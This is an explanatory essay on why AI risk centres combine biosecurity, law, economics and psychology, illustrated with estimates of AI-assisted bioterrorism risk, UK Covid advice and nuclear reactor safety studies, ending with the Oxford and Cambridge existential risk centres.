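# Why AI risk centres combine biosecurity, law, economics and psychology, and how the combination works

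## What AI risk centres are and the argument for combining disciplines

An AI risk centre is an organisation, in a university, government or charity, whose main work is to study and reduce serious harms from artificial intelligence, either alone or in combination with other technologies. Some centres concentrate on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Others work on smaller, more immediate dangers. Centres tend to hire from many disciplines. *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* (University of Cambridge, 2023) announced an institute that joined three research centres and brought together historians, philosophers, computer scientists and robotics experts. Other centres employ biologists, lawyers, economists and psychologists.

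AI risk centres combine disciplines partly because the subject is broad. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) begins with three technical problems: making systems more capable, assuring their performance and aligning their goals with human ones. The other seven cover useful applications, jobs, participation, responsible deployment, geopolitics, governance and philosophy. This breadth shows that many kinds of specialist have something to contribute, but not whether they should work together. That question is easiest to examine through a single risk.

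### Estimating one risk

Estimating the yearly risk of someone using an AI system to help cause a disease outbreak requires knowledge from several disciplines. A computer scientist can find out which questions the system answers well, but may not know why amateurs usually fail in a laboratory. A biologist knows that, but has no special knowledge of how many people want to try. A researcher who studies violent extremists can guess at the number, but not at what a health ministry would do in the first two weeks or what the outbreak would cost.

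The usual first move is to write a threat model, an explicit account of who could cause the harm, by what steps and with what resources. The analyst then turns the account into factors and multiplies them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a bare version:

risk = N × P × H

N is the number of attacks a year, P is the chance that an attack succeeds, and H is the expected harm from a success. For an outbreak, the table splits H into the chance that the disease spreads, the deaths if nobody responds, the share of those deaths that a response prevents, and the cost of each remaining death. Every number in the table is invented.

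| Factor | Who supplies it | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | Psychologists, terrorism researchers | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Biosecurity specialists, with computer scientists for the AI column | 2% | 6% |
| Chance that the disease then spreads widely | Epidemiologists | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if nobody responds | Epidemiologists | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
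| Share of deaths that the response prevents | Public health specialists, lawyers | 50% | 50% |
| Cost of one death | Economists | $10 million | $10 million |

The rise from 2% to 6% is uplift, the increase in what a person can do with an AI system compared with what they could do without it. Multiplying down the columns gives 200 expected deaths a year without AI and 600 with it, so AI adds 400 deaths a year, valued at $4 billion. On these figures, a government should reject a safeguard that costs $5 billion a year, even if it would prevent all 400 added deaths.

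If the true rate of attempts is one a year instead of one in ten years, and every other entry in the table is correct, then AI adds 4,000 deaths a year, valued at $40 billion, and the government has rejected a measure worth much more than it would cost. More care over the other entries would not have prevented this mistake. If the entries were added together, an error in a relatively small one would do little damage, but they are multiplied, so an error in any entry makes the result wrong by the same proportion.

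Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, made a similar estimate for an epidemic deliberately caused by a lone attacker or a very small group. Righetti multiplied six factors: the number of people with the education and money to try, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share who could carry out the rest of the plan without being stopped, the share who would want to, the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, and the death toll. The evidence came from degree statistics, wealth surveys, case histories of terrorist plots, interviews with biosecurity experts, and the record of natural epidemics. Righetti estimated that if AI systems passed two specified tests of practical help, and nobody added safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. To convert the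 extra 12,000 deaths into dollars, Righetti used a US government figure of about $8.75 million for the value of a statistical life, which is the sum people implicitly pay to avoid one expected death, inferred from choices involving small risks. This gave a total of roughly $100 billion a year.

The estimate of 14,000 deaths has a range of 1,200 to 305,000, so the central figure is unreliable. When Righetti asked eleven reviewers for their own estimates, the uncertainty grew at each stage. Their typical range spanned about a factor of ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths. Righetti rated the evidence as good for the number of people with the means and for the death toll, but poor for laboratory success, the wish to cause an epidemic and the chance that a release starts one. No single department could fill those three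 gaps, because they call for laboratory biologists, researchers who study extremists and epidemiologists respectively.

When data are lacking, analysts turn to expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting judgements, often probabilities, from specialists. It then matters which specialists they ask. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) drew on 46 experts in biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 22 generalists who had done well in forecasting tournaments. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI system could match the best of several teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey.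 Both the biologists and the generalists had misjudged the software. AI researchers might have misjudged it too, but the question was within their field.

### Multidisciplinary, interdisciplinary, transdisciplinary

According to the National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025), researchers use several terms interchangeably for research that combines disciplines, and this harms grant decisions and the way teams form.

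Research is multidisciplinary when several disciplines study one subject, each with its own methods, and someone sets their results side by side. Six specialists who each fill in a row of the table and never meet are doing multidisciplinary work. Research is interdisciplinary when disciplines combine concepts, data or methods to produce a result that none could produce alone. A trial that measures how far an AI system helps novices in a laboratory is interdisciplinary because biologists have to design the tasks and computer scientists have to know what the system can be made to do. Transdisciplinary research also involves people outside academia, such as officials or companies, in setting questions and producing answers. For instance, a health ministry might ask for an estimate of hospital demand instead of deaths. The National Academies use "transdisciplinary" differently, for research that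 advances and merges the theories and methods of several disciplines, whether or not outsiders take part.

Integration is the step that joins findings from different disciplines into one estimate, design, text or decision. In the invented example, this step is the multiplication. Multidisciplinary projects often leave integration to one person at the end, while an interdisciplinary team has to do some of it every week.

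### What each field brings to a centre

- Computer scientists test what a system can do, study how training produced that behaviour, and build the safeguards that change it.
- Specialists in biosecurity, the prevention of and defence against deliberate or accidental harm from biological agents, know which steps stop people in practice and which defences would catch them.
- Lawyers work out who may order a company or a citizen to do something, who pays when it goes wrong, and whether a proposed rule would survive in court.
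- Economists put a price on harm and on precaution, and predict what firms and states will do when safety is expensive.
- Psychologists study how attackers, users and the public behave. They also study how experts misjudge small probabilities.
- Philosophers ask what counts as a harm, how to weigh deaths now against the loss of a future, and whether an argument built from several fields holds up.

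Stephen Cave, the philosopher who directed the new Cambridge institute, went further in the University of Cambridge's launch announcement, saying that philosophy can bring the other disciplines into one conversation. He had an interest in the claim, since he was speaking for his own discipline at the launch of an institute he directed.

These fields have always overlapped. In *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) trace the roots of AI safety research partly to early meetings of computer scientists, logicians and psychologists, and partly to mechanism design. In this branch of economics, the designer picks an outcome and then sets up incentives that lead people to it.

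### How the factors change one another

The case for combining disciplines rests on a claim about the world: technical behaviour, human behaviour, incentives and rules affect one another.

If an AI system makes an attack more likely to succeed, more people may think an attack worth trying. Righetti built this into the estimate by doubling the assumed willingness of everyone except biology PhDs once AI help was good enough. A further test in the same work varied the assumptions about people with a science or engineering degree. Raising only their laboratory success rate, to 10%, left expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising only their willingness, to one person in a million, left expected deaths below 33,000. Raising both took the figure past 100,000. Righetti comments that such interactions are hard to measure and that leaving them out may produce a large underestimate. Treating a laboratory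 result as the whole risk can also lead to an overestimate. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* tied a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to only a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak.

Whether anyone uses a technical fix depends on incentives. Davies, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Social Science Is Necessary for Operationalizing Socially Responsible Foundation Models*. Researchers inside Facebook and Instagram found that simple changes to the ranking of posts could lessen the harm to teenagers' mental health. The company closed the research teams and never adopted the changes at scale, because they reduced advertising revenue. How much social media harms teenagers is still disputed, and the paper grants that direct causation is difficult to establish, but the example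 still shows how a company responded to its own finding. Psychologists could describe the problem and engineers could fix it, but without someone who looked at the revenue, they would have wrongly predicted that the company would adopt the fix.

Estimates of technical risk depend on the rules in place. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to complete a demanding laboratory task. The median fell to 0.4% if AI companies also guarded against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. So a biologist who estimates this risk is also, knowingly or not, making a guess about legislation. Legislation in turn affects incentives. Davies and colleagues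 describe a race to the bottom in which the company that spends most on preventing harm loses ground to less scrupulous competitors, and they propose imposing a duty of care on AI model developers to address this.

Specialists usually assume that everything outside their field stays constant, because otherwise they could not get answers. Dean and colleagues observed that each community in AI research has its own limits on what is "in scope", meaning what it is able to model. In the invented table, attempts were set at 0.1 a year, and every entry was correct for the world as it stood when the specialists measured it. Suppose AI then raises the success rate from 2% to 6%, as the computer scientists predicted. People hear that attempts are more likely to succeed, and attempts rise from 0.1 to 0.3 a year. AI-written rumours also make people distrust health advice, so the response prevents 25%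 of deaths instead of 50%. Expected deaths are now 2,700 a year instead of the 600 in the table, and AI's contribution is 2,500 instead of 400. No specialist made an error in their own field, but the estimate of AI's contribution was too low by a factor of about six, and the $5 billion safeguard that looked like a waste would have prevented $25 billion of harm.

### The division-of-labour objection

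None of this proves that the specialists have to share an employer. They could work apart, each among colleagues who can catch their mistakes, and an official or an editor could combine their reports. Governments have long taken advice this way. Working apart also saves the time people from different fields spend learning each other's vocabulary, and research on mixed teams finds difficulties of that sort alongside the benefits.

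Righetti's estimate is fairly good evidence for the objection. A single author, with no biological laboratory or economics department, collected other people's findings and multiplied them. Six subject specialists and five forecasters then entered their own numbers, and their medians were close to Righetti's. They put the yearly risk as rising from 0.1% to 0.6%, compared with Righetti's 0.15% to 1%. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) warns that experts who receive a finished model may drift towards its figures. Still, the exercise produced a usable estimate, and a centre full of specialists might not have produced a better one.

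Disciplines can work separately when the factors they estimate are nearly independent. For example, the value of a statistical life does not depend on how many people attempt an attack, so an editor can copy it from a government manual. Copying the death tolls of past epidemics is nearly as safe.

It can also cope with some dependence. People often say that multiplying probabilities assumes independence, and that is a mistake. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* writes the chance of a successful attack as

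P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where each p is the chance of passing one stage given that the attacker has passed all the earlier ones. With that condition attached, the product is exact, however strongly the stages depend on each other. The editor therefore has to ask the epidemiologist for the chance of wide spread after an attack by someone who got that far with an AI system's help, which may differ from the chance of wide spread in general. To put the question that way, the editor must already know how the computer scientist's answer bears on the epidemiologist's. An editor who knows this much of each field has begun to do interdisciplinary work alone.

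Trouble starts when one cause moves several factors at once. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) considers what more wars among smaller states would do to catastrophic terrorism, and judges a rise in the rate of attempts and a rise in their success both likely, with greater severity a realistic possibility. Averages from separate reports hide such a link. For two uncertain quantities X and Y, the average of the product is

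E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

and the last term, the covariance, is positive when the two tend to rise together. Some more invented numbers show its size. In a calm world there are 0.05 attempts a year and 2% succeed; in a world with more wars there are 0.35 and 10% succeed; the two worlds are equally likely. The psychologist correctly reports an average of 0.2 attempts. The biologist correctly reports an average success rate of 6%. The editor multiplies them and gets 0.012 successful attacks a year. The right answer is the average of 0.001 and 0.035, which is 0.018, half as much again. Neither report contains the missing piece, so no amount of careful editing will recover it.

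Factors that affect each other in both directions are even harder to handle. Better safeguards discourage attackers, fewer attacks weaken the case for paying for safeguards, and weaker safeguards bring the attackers back. A single round of reports cannot settle the outcome, so the specialists have to revise their figures in light of one another's. Even a careful model can leave out links between factors. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* treats every step of an attack as a success or a failure, and acknowledges that it therefore misses partial successes, which can change the odds of later steps.

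Britain tried something like this division of labour on a large scale during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022 and drew on more than 350 scientists, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). It included experts in medicine, epidemiology, virology and behavioural science, and its advice was "limited to scientific matters". Economic advice came separately from the Treasury, whose analysis the Economics Observatory called considerably more opaque than SAGE's. Ministers were expected to combine the two.

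The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found little evidence that substantive economic modelling reached decision-makers in any of the four nations. It concluded, in a passage that East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reprints, that this made it harder to balance harms. Nobody had the job of combining the evidence either, which surprised Robert Harrison, an official who had come from national security, as he told the Inquiry's hearing of 27 November 2025. In foreign policy, the Joint Intelligence Committee brings all the evidence together for ministers, but domestic policy had no equivalent.

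The factors were also closely linked. Infection and restrictions both kept people out of shops, and Robert Joyce, in an expert report to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, called their economic effects "very difficult to separate". In August 2020 the Treasury subsidised restaurant meals to revive the hospitality trade. openDemocracy reported from the hearings that the government's chief scientific and medical advisers and the members of SAGE were not asked about the scheme before its launch. Academics later concluded that it had contributed to the second wave of infections, but Rishi Sunak, the chancellor behind it, denied this to the Inquiry, according to the BBC's *What is the UK Covid inquiry and how does it work?*. Whatever the size of the effect in this case, filling restaurants during an epidemic affects the spread of disease as well as the economy.

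Defenders of separate work can fairly reply that the pandemic tested the arrangement with one of the reports mostly missing and no editor, so it is little guide to how the arrangement would work with both in place. They can add that consulting SAGE before the restaurant scheme's launch would have been enough, without a joint institute. The British government's reforms mostly follow that view. In its response to the Inquiry, the UK government (2026) promised to broaden the range of disciplines on the register from which SAGE draws its members. It also pointed to new crisis guidance that allows technical advice to cover social and economic factors as well as public health. It kept SAGE and the Treasury as separate bodies. The Inquiry's first report had gone further, as the BBC noted, and recommended a new independent body to advise on civil emergencies, combining scientific and socio-economic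 expertise.

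## Nuclear reactor safety: engineers, economists, psychologists and lawyers on one risk

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wanted to estimate the risk of a meltdown at a commercial reactor, but none had ever happened, so there were no records to count. Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes how the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rasmussen proposed to calculate the chance of failure for countless chains of components and combine the results.

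The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which replaced the AEC as regulator in January 1975, published the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) that October. The study, better known by its report number, WASH-1400, took three years, sixty people and about $4 million. Some officials had wanted the method to prove that reactors were safe, according to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history on the NRC's blog.

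### Event trees and fault trees

Conventional safety analysis specified enough backup equipment to keep a reactor's safety systems working, but did not cover what would happen if they failed completely. According to the NRC study's appendix on event trees, Rasmussen's team treated every failure as possible and gave each one a probability.

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next, branching at each safety system according to whether it works. The probability at each branch comes from a fault tree, which traces the failure of that system back to its causes. Gates show how the causes combine. At an "and" gate, all the causes must occur for the failure to happen, while at an "or" gate any one is enough.

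Take an invented reactor in which a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. Emergency cooling then has to start. It fails if the power supply fails, which has a chance of 1 in 10,000, or if both of its pumps fail, and each pump has a chance of 1 in 100. If the pumps fail independently, the fault tree gives

P(cooling fails) ≈ 0.0001 + (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.0002

Now suppose that the same technician services both pumps on the same afternoon, from the same faulty instructions. When one pump has failed, the chance that the other has failed too is no longer 1 in 100 but 1 in 10:

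P(cooling fails) ≈ 0.0001 + (0.01 × 0.1) = 0.0011

Without cooling, the core melts. In this example, the containment building then lets radioactivity escape one time in ten. The event tree has three paths.

| After the pipe breaks | Pumps fail independently | Pumps share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling works, no melt | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 1,000 years |
| Core melts, containment holds | Once in 5.6 million years | Once in 1 million years |
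| Core melts, radioactivity escapes | Once in 50 million years | Once in 9 million years |

Engineers call this a common cause failure. It makes a release more than five times as likely, even though each pump is as reliable as before. An analyst who understood the pumps but not how the plant organised its maintenance would have missed it.

Rasmussen's team traced thousands of such paths, using failure records for pumps, pipes and valves and estimates of how often operators and maintenance crews make mistakes. They needed other fields to estimate how many people a melted core would kill. They combined the size of a release with weather records from reactor sites and census counts of people living nearby, which gave 140,000 combinations, and then applied a model of what radiation does to the body.

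They estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and expected most melts to kill nobody. Across 100 reactors, they expected an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths about once in a million years. The summary compared this with the chance of a meteorite killing as many people. The worst case they calculated had 3,300 early deaths.

### The Lewis review

The summary gave these probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction. Critics did not believe it, and in 1977 the NRC asked seven specialists led by the physicist Harold Lewis, including past critics and defenders, to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound and an important advance. They could not tell whether the study's estimate of the probability of a core melt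 was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error range was much too narrow.

Their most striking example concerned control rods, which stop the chain reaction. Rasmussen's team needed the chance that three neighbouring rods would fail together, and had no data on it. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 tries. If the rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a trillion. If one rod failure in a hundred takes the others with it, the chance is 1 in a million. The team took these as a lower and an upper bound and used the geometric mean, the square root of their product:

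√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

An ordinary average of the same two bounds is about 1 in 2 million, roughly 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the procedure's arbitrariness "boggles the mind". They did not think this calculation affected the final result more than many others did, so it was not necessarily wrong by anything like a factor of 500. But an uncertainty of a factor of five is hard to defend when the choice between two kinds of average can change one input that much.

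The reviewers also objected that the team had studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without widening the error range. They doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the team claimed. Other errors overstated the risk. For example, the team had not allowed for operators improvising during an accident, as the staff of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had done during a fire in 1975. Outsiders could not easily find these problems because the team's report was so hard to follow that proper peer review was nearly impossible.

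The electricity industry's research institute disagreed with part of this. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's figures were probably too pessimistic and, if too optimistic, were off by a factor of less than four. In January 1979 the NRC sided with the Lewis committee, withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and accepted that the peer review had been inadequate. WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, quotes the NRC as adding that it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable.

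Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water drain away, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. Containment held nearly all the radioactivity. The study's central figure implied a chance of about 1.5% that a core would melt during the roughly 300 reactor-years that large American commercial reactors had run. One accident cannot show that the figure was wrong, but this one does support the study's finding that small leaks and human error contribute heavily to the risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained the year before that the regulator's research and rules did not reflect this finding.

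So the trees were better at ranking dangers than at estimating the total risk. The NRC still uses the method widely, but combines the probabilities with engineers' qualitative judgement.

### Looking for acceptable risk in economic data

Even a perfect estimate of the risk would not have told anyone whether to build reactors. Rasmussen's team said so in its summary and left the acceptable level of risk to "a broader segment of society". Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, had already tried, in 1969, to find out what society would accept without asking people. He used revealed preference, the economists' practice of inferring what people want from what they do. If people take a dangerous job for higher pay, or keep driving although cars kill, their behaviour shows how much risk they will accept for a given benefit.

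Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, report that Starr assumed that national accident records show consistent patterns and that the preferences behind them last long enough to be useful for prediction. Starr plotted deaths against benefits for mining, motoring, flying, electric power and other activities, and drew three tentative conclusions. The public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The death rate from disease acts as a yardstick for other risks. Accepted risk rises with roughly the third power of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

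Otway and Cohen then reworked the same data. Starr had compared miners' accident rates with their whole wage, but even safe jobs pay something. After they subtracted $2 an hour for ordinary work, the relation between risk and extra pay was close to a straight line. For voluntary activities, the best fit was a power of 1.8 instead of Starr's 3. For involuntary activities it was about 6, from only three usable points. The fitted lines for voluntary and involuntary risks also crossed, so the ratio between them was not a constant 1,000. Moving a single point could change the results greatly, and a point's position depended heavily on how the benefit was valued. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, while another reasonable method gave about $100.

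These are faults in one data set, and better data could have fixed some of them. The value of a statistical life, which Righetti used to price deaths from an epidemic, still rests on similar comparisons of pay and danger. A deeper objection in the same paper is that people act on the risks they perceive, often with poor information, while accident records contain only the risks they actually ran. Records of what people tolerated in the past also cannot show what they would have chosen if they had known more.

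### Asking people directly

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues tried the other approach, expressed preference, which means asking people directly. They gave 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, a list of 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, vaccination, handguns and nuclear power. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) describes the procedure and repeats it almost unchanged.

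Some participants judged total benefit to society, and others judged the risk of death. Both groups gave the lowest item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a risk score of 200 meant an item was 20 times as risky as the lowest. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it would have to be. Finally, they rated every item on nine seven-point scales.

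| Characteristic of the risk | 1 | 7 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Voluntary | Involuntary | Unknown risk |
| Timing of harm | Immediate | Delayed | Unknown risk |
| Known to those exposed | Precisely | Not known | Unknown risk |
| Known to science | Precisely | Not known | Unknown risk |
| Novelty | New | Old | Unknown risk |
| Deaths per event | One at a time | Many at once | Dread risk |
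| Gut reaction | Calm | Dread | Dread risk |
| Outcome of a mishap | Certainly not fatal | Certainly fatal | Dread risk |
| Personal control | Uncontrollable | Controllable | Dread risk, in later studies |

The last column comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated ratings. Risks that people rated as new also tended to be rated high on delay and poor understanding, so one factor could represent all these scales.

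Participants thought most current risks were too high, which counts against Starr's assumption that society had already settled on an acceptable level. The current risks they perceived had little to do with the benefits, but the risks they said they would accept rose with the benefits. The two factors helped to predict how much risk they would accept for a given benefit.

A later paper by the same group, *Rating the Risks*, compared such judgements with the best available estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the items. Experts seemed to treat risk and yearly deaths as the same thing, because their ratings followed the death counts so closely. Lay people's ratings followed the counts only moderately. League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item, while experts ranked it much lower. The lay groups scored nuclear power at or near the bad end of every scale, but did not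 do this for X-rays, which also expose people to radiation, or for electricity from other sources.

Death counts for an average year don't show how bad people think a disaster could be, so the psychologists also asked how many times more people would die in a disastrous year than in a normal one. Nearly 40% of respondents gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter implied at least 100,000. Rasmussen's team put the maximum at 3,300 early deaths. Part of the gap between the public and the experts was therefore a disagreement about facts, and Rasmussen's team could have been right or wrong. Ratings of dread and deadliness, together with people's own death estimates for normal and disastrous years, predicted the League members' and students' risk scores almost perfectly, but none of the nine scales predicted the experts'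 scores.

This result is strong evidence about averages over a list of hazards, but weaker evidence about causes. Someone who already believes that reactors are deadly will report dread, so dread could be a consequence of high perceived risk rather than its cause. The original sample was also small and unusual, but in 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 Americans online and found almost the same ranking and the same two factors, with dread now more influential. Their participants gave nuclear power an average risk score of 64 and motor vehicles 50, although cars kill far more people.

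Slovic argued in *Perception of risk* (1987) that regulators need to understand how the public thinks about risk, because otherwise even well-meant policies may fail. He also argued that an accident works as a signal. Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths, but people took it as a sign that nobody fully understood the technology, and utilities and their customers paid heavily for the stricter rules and lost confidence that followed. An analysis that counted only deaths would have missed nearly all of this cost.

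### The liability cap

Lawyers and economists had worked on the same risk earlier, when the issue was who would pay for an accident. Under ordinary American law, a company that injures people compensates them, which helps the victims and gives the company a reason to be careful. In the 1950s, insurers would cover a reactor for at most $60 million. WASH-740, a 1957 government study, estimated that a very large accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage. Lewis and colleagues note that nobody at the time thought the probability of such an accident could be estimated. Companies refused to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them.

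In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped liability for a nuclear accident at $560 million. Operators bought $60 million of insurance, and the government promised to cover the other $500 million.

To an economist, the cap is a subsidy whose size depends on the engineers' probabilities. The NRC study estimated the yearly chance of property damage per reactor as 1 in 100,000 for $150 million, 1 in a million for $1 billion, and 1 in a billion for the maximum, $14 billion. A smooth curve through those points gives average damage above the cap of a little over $1,000 per reactor per year, which is a trivial subsidy. If large accidents are 1,000 times more likely than the study estimated, the subsidy is over $1 million. Opponents of the Act asked why an industry with so small a risk needed protection from it. Its defenders could answer that insurers had no accident records to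 set a price from, and not enough money to cover one enormous loss, however unlikely.

Lawyers asked whether Congress could cap liability and deny victims their right to full compensation. A federal court in North Carolina held that it could not, partly because the cap encouraged carelessness about safety. The Supreme Court reversed in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). It reasoned that victims received an assured fund in exchange for an uncertain lawsuit, that licensing still enforced safety, and that a utility would lose heavily in any serious accident. The last two points are predictions about how regulators and companies behave, and legal training does not equip a judge to test them.

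The liability cap also matters less than it seems, because a bankrupt company can't pay more than its assets, whatever the law says. The same problem arises with liability for AI harm. Congress reduced it for nuclear power in 1975 by requiring every reactor owner to pay a charge for each of its reactors when damages from an accident exceed the first layer of insurance. By 2024 this arrangement had raised the available sum to about $16 billion, nearly all of it from the industry. It also gives each company a financial reason to care how the others run their plants.

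### Who should decide what counts as risk

The psychologists changed how agencies communicate more than how they set limits. Fischhoff wrote *Risk*, a guide to risk controversies, for a committee of the National Research Council, the arm of the National Academies that writes advisory reports. The reactor regulator continued to measure risk in deaths. Its 1986 safety goals state that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of dying in an accident, or to their risk of dying from cancer, and they give no extra weight to dread.

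*Understanding Risk* (1996), a report by another committee of the National Research Council, proposed a larger change. Agencies usually had scientists finish an analysis and then summarise it for whoever had to decide. The committee wanted analysis and deliberation to run side by side from the start. Analysis answers factual questions by methods that other experts can check. In deliberation, officials, scientists and the people affected decide together which harms to examine and what the findings mean for the decision. Deliberation shapes the analysis and the results feed the next discussion, which makes the work transdisciplinary. The cycle repeats as often as the decision requires.

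Such a process might have changed WASH-1400. Rasmussen's team calculated delayed cancers and contaminated land, but the summary's main comparisons with other disasters used early deaths. People living near a plant could have asked at the beginning that the summary give equal prominence to the land they might have to leave. They could not have corrected the square root in the control-rod calculation; that correction needed better peer review.

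Critics objected that public perception should not set safety policy. Stephen Breyer, then a federal judge, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that public alarm pushes legislators to spend enormous sums on tiny risks while larger ones go untreated. He wanted a small group of expert officials, insulated from politics, to set priorities across agencies. The argument has force because money spent on a dreaded risk can't be spent on a less feared one. If $100 million could prevent either ten deaths from radiation or a hundred from road accidents, ninety more people would die if it were spent on radiation because the public dreads it more.

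That arithmetic assumes that all deaths count equally and that the estimates are right. Someone who prefers a hundred separate deaths to one disaster that kills a hundred and empties a town is expressing a value, which engineers can't refute with a fault tree. But someone who expects a reactor accident to kill 100,000 people may be wrong about the facts, and in that case the right response is better information rather than a stricter rule. The psychologists' risk ratings mix values with factual beliefs. A regulator who wants to respect the values without adopting the errors has to separate them, and would need psychologists to find out what people believe and engineers to check whether it is true.

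## Two university centres for extreme risks, at Oxford and Cambridge

The people who argued about reactor risk mostly worked for different employers. Two British universities instead tried keeping many kinds of specialist together permanently and letting them choose which dangers to study. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford ran from 2005 to April 2024, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge dates from 2012. The Oxford institute brought together unusual people and left them to talk to each other, while the Cambridge centre relied more on set procedures that brought in outsiders.

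Most of the facts in the table come from two insider sources. Sandberg (2024), one of the first researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, recounts its history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* and warns that the account is neither unbiased nor complete. The *About us* page of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk gives a shorter account of the Cambridge centre.

| | Oxford | Cambridge |
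|---|---|---|
| Founders | Nick Bostrom, a philosopher | Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal; Huw Price, a philosopher; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype |
| Start | 2005 | 2012, with the first postdoctoral researchers in 2015 |
| Home in the university | Faculty of Philosophy | Since 2023, the Institute for Technology and Humanity |
| Funders include | James Martin, the reinsurer Amlin, the European Research Council, Open Philanthropy | Templeton World Charity Foundation, David and Claudia Harding Foundation |
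| Staff | About 40 at the peak | 14 full-time |
| Main subjects | Human enhancement, existential risk, AI safety and governance, biological risk, the far future | Biological, environmental and AI risks, and methods for managing extreme risks in general |

### Recruiting and shielding at Oxford

James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, and a small part of it funded Bostrom and a few colleagues for three years. Sandberg writes that academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline. The institute began with none of these, so other money would have been hard to find.

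Ough interviewed Bostrom and several former staff for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, which receives money from the institute's largest donor. Bostrom said he had looked for people who were intelligent and willing to work where no clear method existed yet. Senior staff came to include Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher, and Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology. The institute ended up with many more non-philosophers than philosophers, although it belonged to the philosophy faculty.

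Suitable researchers were scarce. Sandberg recalls that applicants often seemed too narrowly focused and had little interest in connecting their work with anyone else's. In 2018 the institute began to train its own researchers. A Research Scholars Programme gave young researchers two years to learn and explore, and a scholarship scheme supported Oxford doctoral students in subjects such as law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology.

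Researchers had no teaching duties and, over time, less and less pressure to publish in journals. The institute held very few planning meetings. Because it was nearly impossible to dismiss anyone from an Oxford post, the institute offered two- or three-year contracts and extended only about 30% of them, which let it hire people who might not work out. This arrangement temporarily freed researchers from the usual career pressures but did not offer them a long-term career path.

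The researchers' freedom to choose their topics also depended on their funders. In the early years, the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they wrote some papers on less relevant topics to bring in money and fit in with the academics around them. They worked on an EU project about the ethics of human enhancement, and staff later studied insurance for Amlin. Before 2016, the institute received a little over £4 million from Martin's school at Oxford, Amlin and private donors. Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Sandberg says this money let staff expand in whatever direction they thought would matter most.

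### What the mixture produced

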